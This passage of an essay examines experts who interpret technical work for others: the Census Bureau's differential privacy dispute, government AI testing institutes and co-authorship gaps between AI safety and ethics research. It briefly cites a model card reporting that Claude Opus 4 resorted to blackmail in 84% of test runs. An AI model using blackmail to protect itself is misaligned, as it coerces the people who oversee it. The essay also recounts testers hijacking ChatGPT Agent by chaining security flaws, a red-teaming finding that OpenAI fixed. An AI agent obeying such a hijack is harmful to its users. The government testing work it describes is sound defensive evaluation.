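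| Redistricting officials, who redraw electoral districts | Accurate populations for small areas | The demonstration data | Unaltered block populations |
| Tribal leaders | Accurate counts of tribal areas and a clear explanation | Several consultations | Plain language, and a promise to leave certain counts unaltered |

The code was useful only to the first group. An early version had 62,572 lines of Python, according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020). The demonstration data were more useful, because a demographer could compare them with the published 2010 figures without reading any code.

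At one workshop, users of the data found serious distortions. Noise can produce impossible figures, such as a negative number of residents, and the Bureau's program replaced them with whole numbers of zero or more. This correction caused the distortions, so the Bureau changed the program's design. It also chose a much higher ε than it had first proposed, which made the figures more accurate but weakened the privacy guarantee. The shared data therefore worked as a good boundary object, since the users' findings changed the Bureau's work.

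Computer scientists wanted the noisy figures from before the correction so they could calculate the errors properly. The Bureau refused, partly because it worried that a second set of figures would leave people unsure which was true. More than 50 researchers, technologists and city officials asked for the noisy figures in 2021. In April 2023 the Bureau released those behind its 2010 demonstration data.

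Redistricting officials had a different complaint, about the population counts. They build districts of nearly equal population out of census blocks, and in 2010 the Bureau had published each block's population as counted. In 2020 it left the state totals alone but altered the population figure for every smaller area. Some critics doubted that any value of ε could protect privacy well enough and still keep the data accurate enough for redistricting. Alabama sued in March 2021, alleging that the Bureau had "intentionally skewed" the data. That June, a federal court refused to block the new method.

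Openness also damaged trust in the older figures. Many people had assumed the census was just a count and now learned that the Bureau had been altering its data for decades. boyd and Sarathy argue in *Differential Perspectives* that the change exposed "statistical illusions" about the census and weakened trust in the Bureau itself.

### "Beware objects without experts"

The Bureau had also produced blog posts, videos, handbooks and webinars for people without technical training. The National Congress of American Indians still complained in July 2022 that the consultations with tribal leaders had been far too technical to be meaningful. The Bureau needed precise terms to get useful criticism from computer scientists, but other people could not follow them.

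Abdu and colleagues conclude that "boundary objects cannot travel alone". Each community needed someone it already trusted who could also understand the method. That person could have explained to tribal leaders how the noise would affect their counts, and to the Bureau which errors would do the most harm. Their warning to "beware objects without experts" also applies to model cards, which companies often publish without anyone to explain them.

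The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Abdu and colleagues did not interview anyone or compare a community that had a trusted expert with one that had none. They also leave it to later research to determine what good interpreters would do.

A good interpreter would not have resolved every disagreement. Alabama's officials could have understood the method perfectly and still wanted unaltered block counts. The Bureau also decided for itself what the confidentiality law required, then invited a debate centred on ε, a narrow focus that Abdu and colleagues criticise. Even a very clear explanation of ε would only have helped tribal leaders discuss the one choice the Bureau had offered them.

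Specialists sometimes need to learn as well. After the dispute, the privacy researcher Jeremy Seeman urged his colleagues, in *Perspective* (2024), to be more receptive to the practical problems of people who have to run such systems.

### Interactional expertise

The Bureau's interpreters would have needed what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists about their work. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) distinguishes this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. People acquire interactional expertise mainly by talking with specialists over a long time.

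Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same seven technical questions, and nine experts tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins, even though he could not have built or run a detector. But seven written answers are a small test, and a person can speak a field's language fluently and still make bad decisions about it.

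Nadya had a similar ability at the aircraft office. She left the stress analysis to Samir, but she predicted that the plate would win approval because its designers had made it far stronger than necessary. She also knew the airline well enough to get the missing fact with one phone call.

Even if she had never trained a model, a lawyer with interactional expertise in AI could read the blackmail passage in the card for Claude Opus 4 and notice that it gives a rate of 84% without the number of runs. She could then ask an engineer how much the rate might vary, and recognise an evasive answer.

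In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) use later work by Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman to describe AI ethics. They think the field has no shared language yet, but may have "ambassadors" who help its disciplines communicate. The word "fair" is one difficulty. A computer scientist may want a mathematical definition, such as equal error rates for two groups, while a lawyer may ask whether an employer had a legitimate reason to treat the groups differently.

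Moats and colleagues don't want ambassadors to erase such differences. They report that disagreements led to the most useful changes of direction in their own project, which brought together sociologists, computer scientists, a legal scholar and others. This is their own account of one project, but it points to a real danger. An interpreter who tells a regulator that a model is "fair", without saying in which sense, makes the conversation easier by hiding what the two sides should be arguing about.

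### Government testing bodies

Governments have tried to employ people with both kinds of expertise. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States created a similar body soon afterwards. Their researchers can test models and advise officials who can't do the testing themselves.

Both bodies have depended mainly on companies' cooperation, and the access they get varies. Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. OpenAI has given the institute much more access. In September 2025 it said it had given the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the programs that monitor users' requests. People who download a system card get none of this access.

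With that access, government testers can find mistakes in a company's own assessment. OpenAI said the British testers sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but the centre's testers combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

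These examples come from OpenAI, which had reason to choose ones that ended well. They still show that the testing achieved something a better template could not have, because if OpenAI had filled in a form before the test, it would have honestly reported that its protections were working.

### The American centre and the White House

The American testing body, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science policy official, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

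In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the agency's story as carried by ABC News, also reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

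Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass American companies. The fear is reasonable, because the administration wants those companies to lead the world in AI, but neither news report shows that anyone has changed a result. According to The Information, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October, but that timing doesn't show that they stopped its reports.

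Other people quoted in the coverage think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, since an official who works near the president may find it easier to get action on a finding. But a political office has more reason than a technical one to care which results come out, so the move could also make the checking less reliable.

The informality is a separate problem. If CAISSI's staff answer informally to the White House, a legislator can't easily find out who decided to withhold a report. The senior engineer at the aircraft manufacturer also answered to two bosses, but everyone knew who they were and what his approval meant.

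The Census Bureau provided plenty of documents but too few people to interpret them. CAISSI, by contrast, employs people who can interpret AI tests but publishes nothing for others to use. American car regulators publish their crash-test data, so buyers don't have to trust the manufacturer or the White House. CAISSI could restore some confidence by publishing again, especially if its reports included bad results for American models.

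Britain's institute is also part of a government department, so its independence depends on ministers. Its larger budget lets it employ more testers but doesn't protect them from political pressure.

### Careers between fields

The people these bodies need often have unusual careers. Columbia University sociologists Anna Thieser, Jack LaViolette and Gil Eyal presented *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* at a conference in August 2026. They describe AI safety as a trading zone between universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments. They examined safety experiments, job advertisements and who publishes with whom, and found that people with mixed credentials connect academia and industry.

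An earlier version of the research covered 168 advertisements from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. According to the page for Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with commercial inventiveness, technical skill with a talent for communication, and independent thinking with an ability to work well in teams.

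Thieser and her colleagues think the ambiguity behind these contradictions is useful, rather than a sign of an immature field, because it lets organisations with different aims take part. That fits what Star and Griesemer found at the museum in Berkeley. But a job advertisement shows only what an employer hopes for, and one charity's job board can't represent every employer.

The same ambiguity makes independence harder to judge. A researcher who has worked at an AI company can explain its documents to officials better than most people, but may also hope to work there again. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the census study with three other researchers, was also a senior White House technology official when it appeared. The study disclosed her government role. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers take the conflict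 into account.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one divide within AI more precisely in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then looked at who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one of the two communities.

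The paper also gives separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may seem odd that both are lower than the overall figure, but the arithmetic works. Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. Those 17 count against both communities separately but only once in the total:

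- Safety: 47 / (47 + 17) ≈ 73%
- Ethics: 36 / (36 + 17) ≈ 68%
- Overall: (47 + 36) / 100 = 83%

The figures fit this well only if the calculation leaves out researchers who matched keywords from both fields or assigns them to one side. These researchers make up about half the network (2,328 of 4,564), so the 83.1% may make the communities look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. The links are still vulnerable to those few people leaving.

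They propose shared tests that would give the two groups a reason to work together. One test might require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups of people fairly.

This divide differs from the one between engineers and governance professionals. A computer scientist who studies bias and one who studies deception may never write a paper together, but either could explain an error rate to the other in a few minutes. A safety researcher and a legislator's aide may agree about which risks matter, yet the aide may be unable to interpret the researcher's test results. Joint papers would be a poor measure of this second gap because regulators and lawyers seldom write for computer science conferences. A better study would count how often governance professionals sit in on tests, and how often the two groups work in each other's organisations or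 sign joint evaluations.
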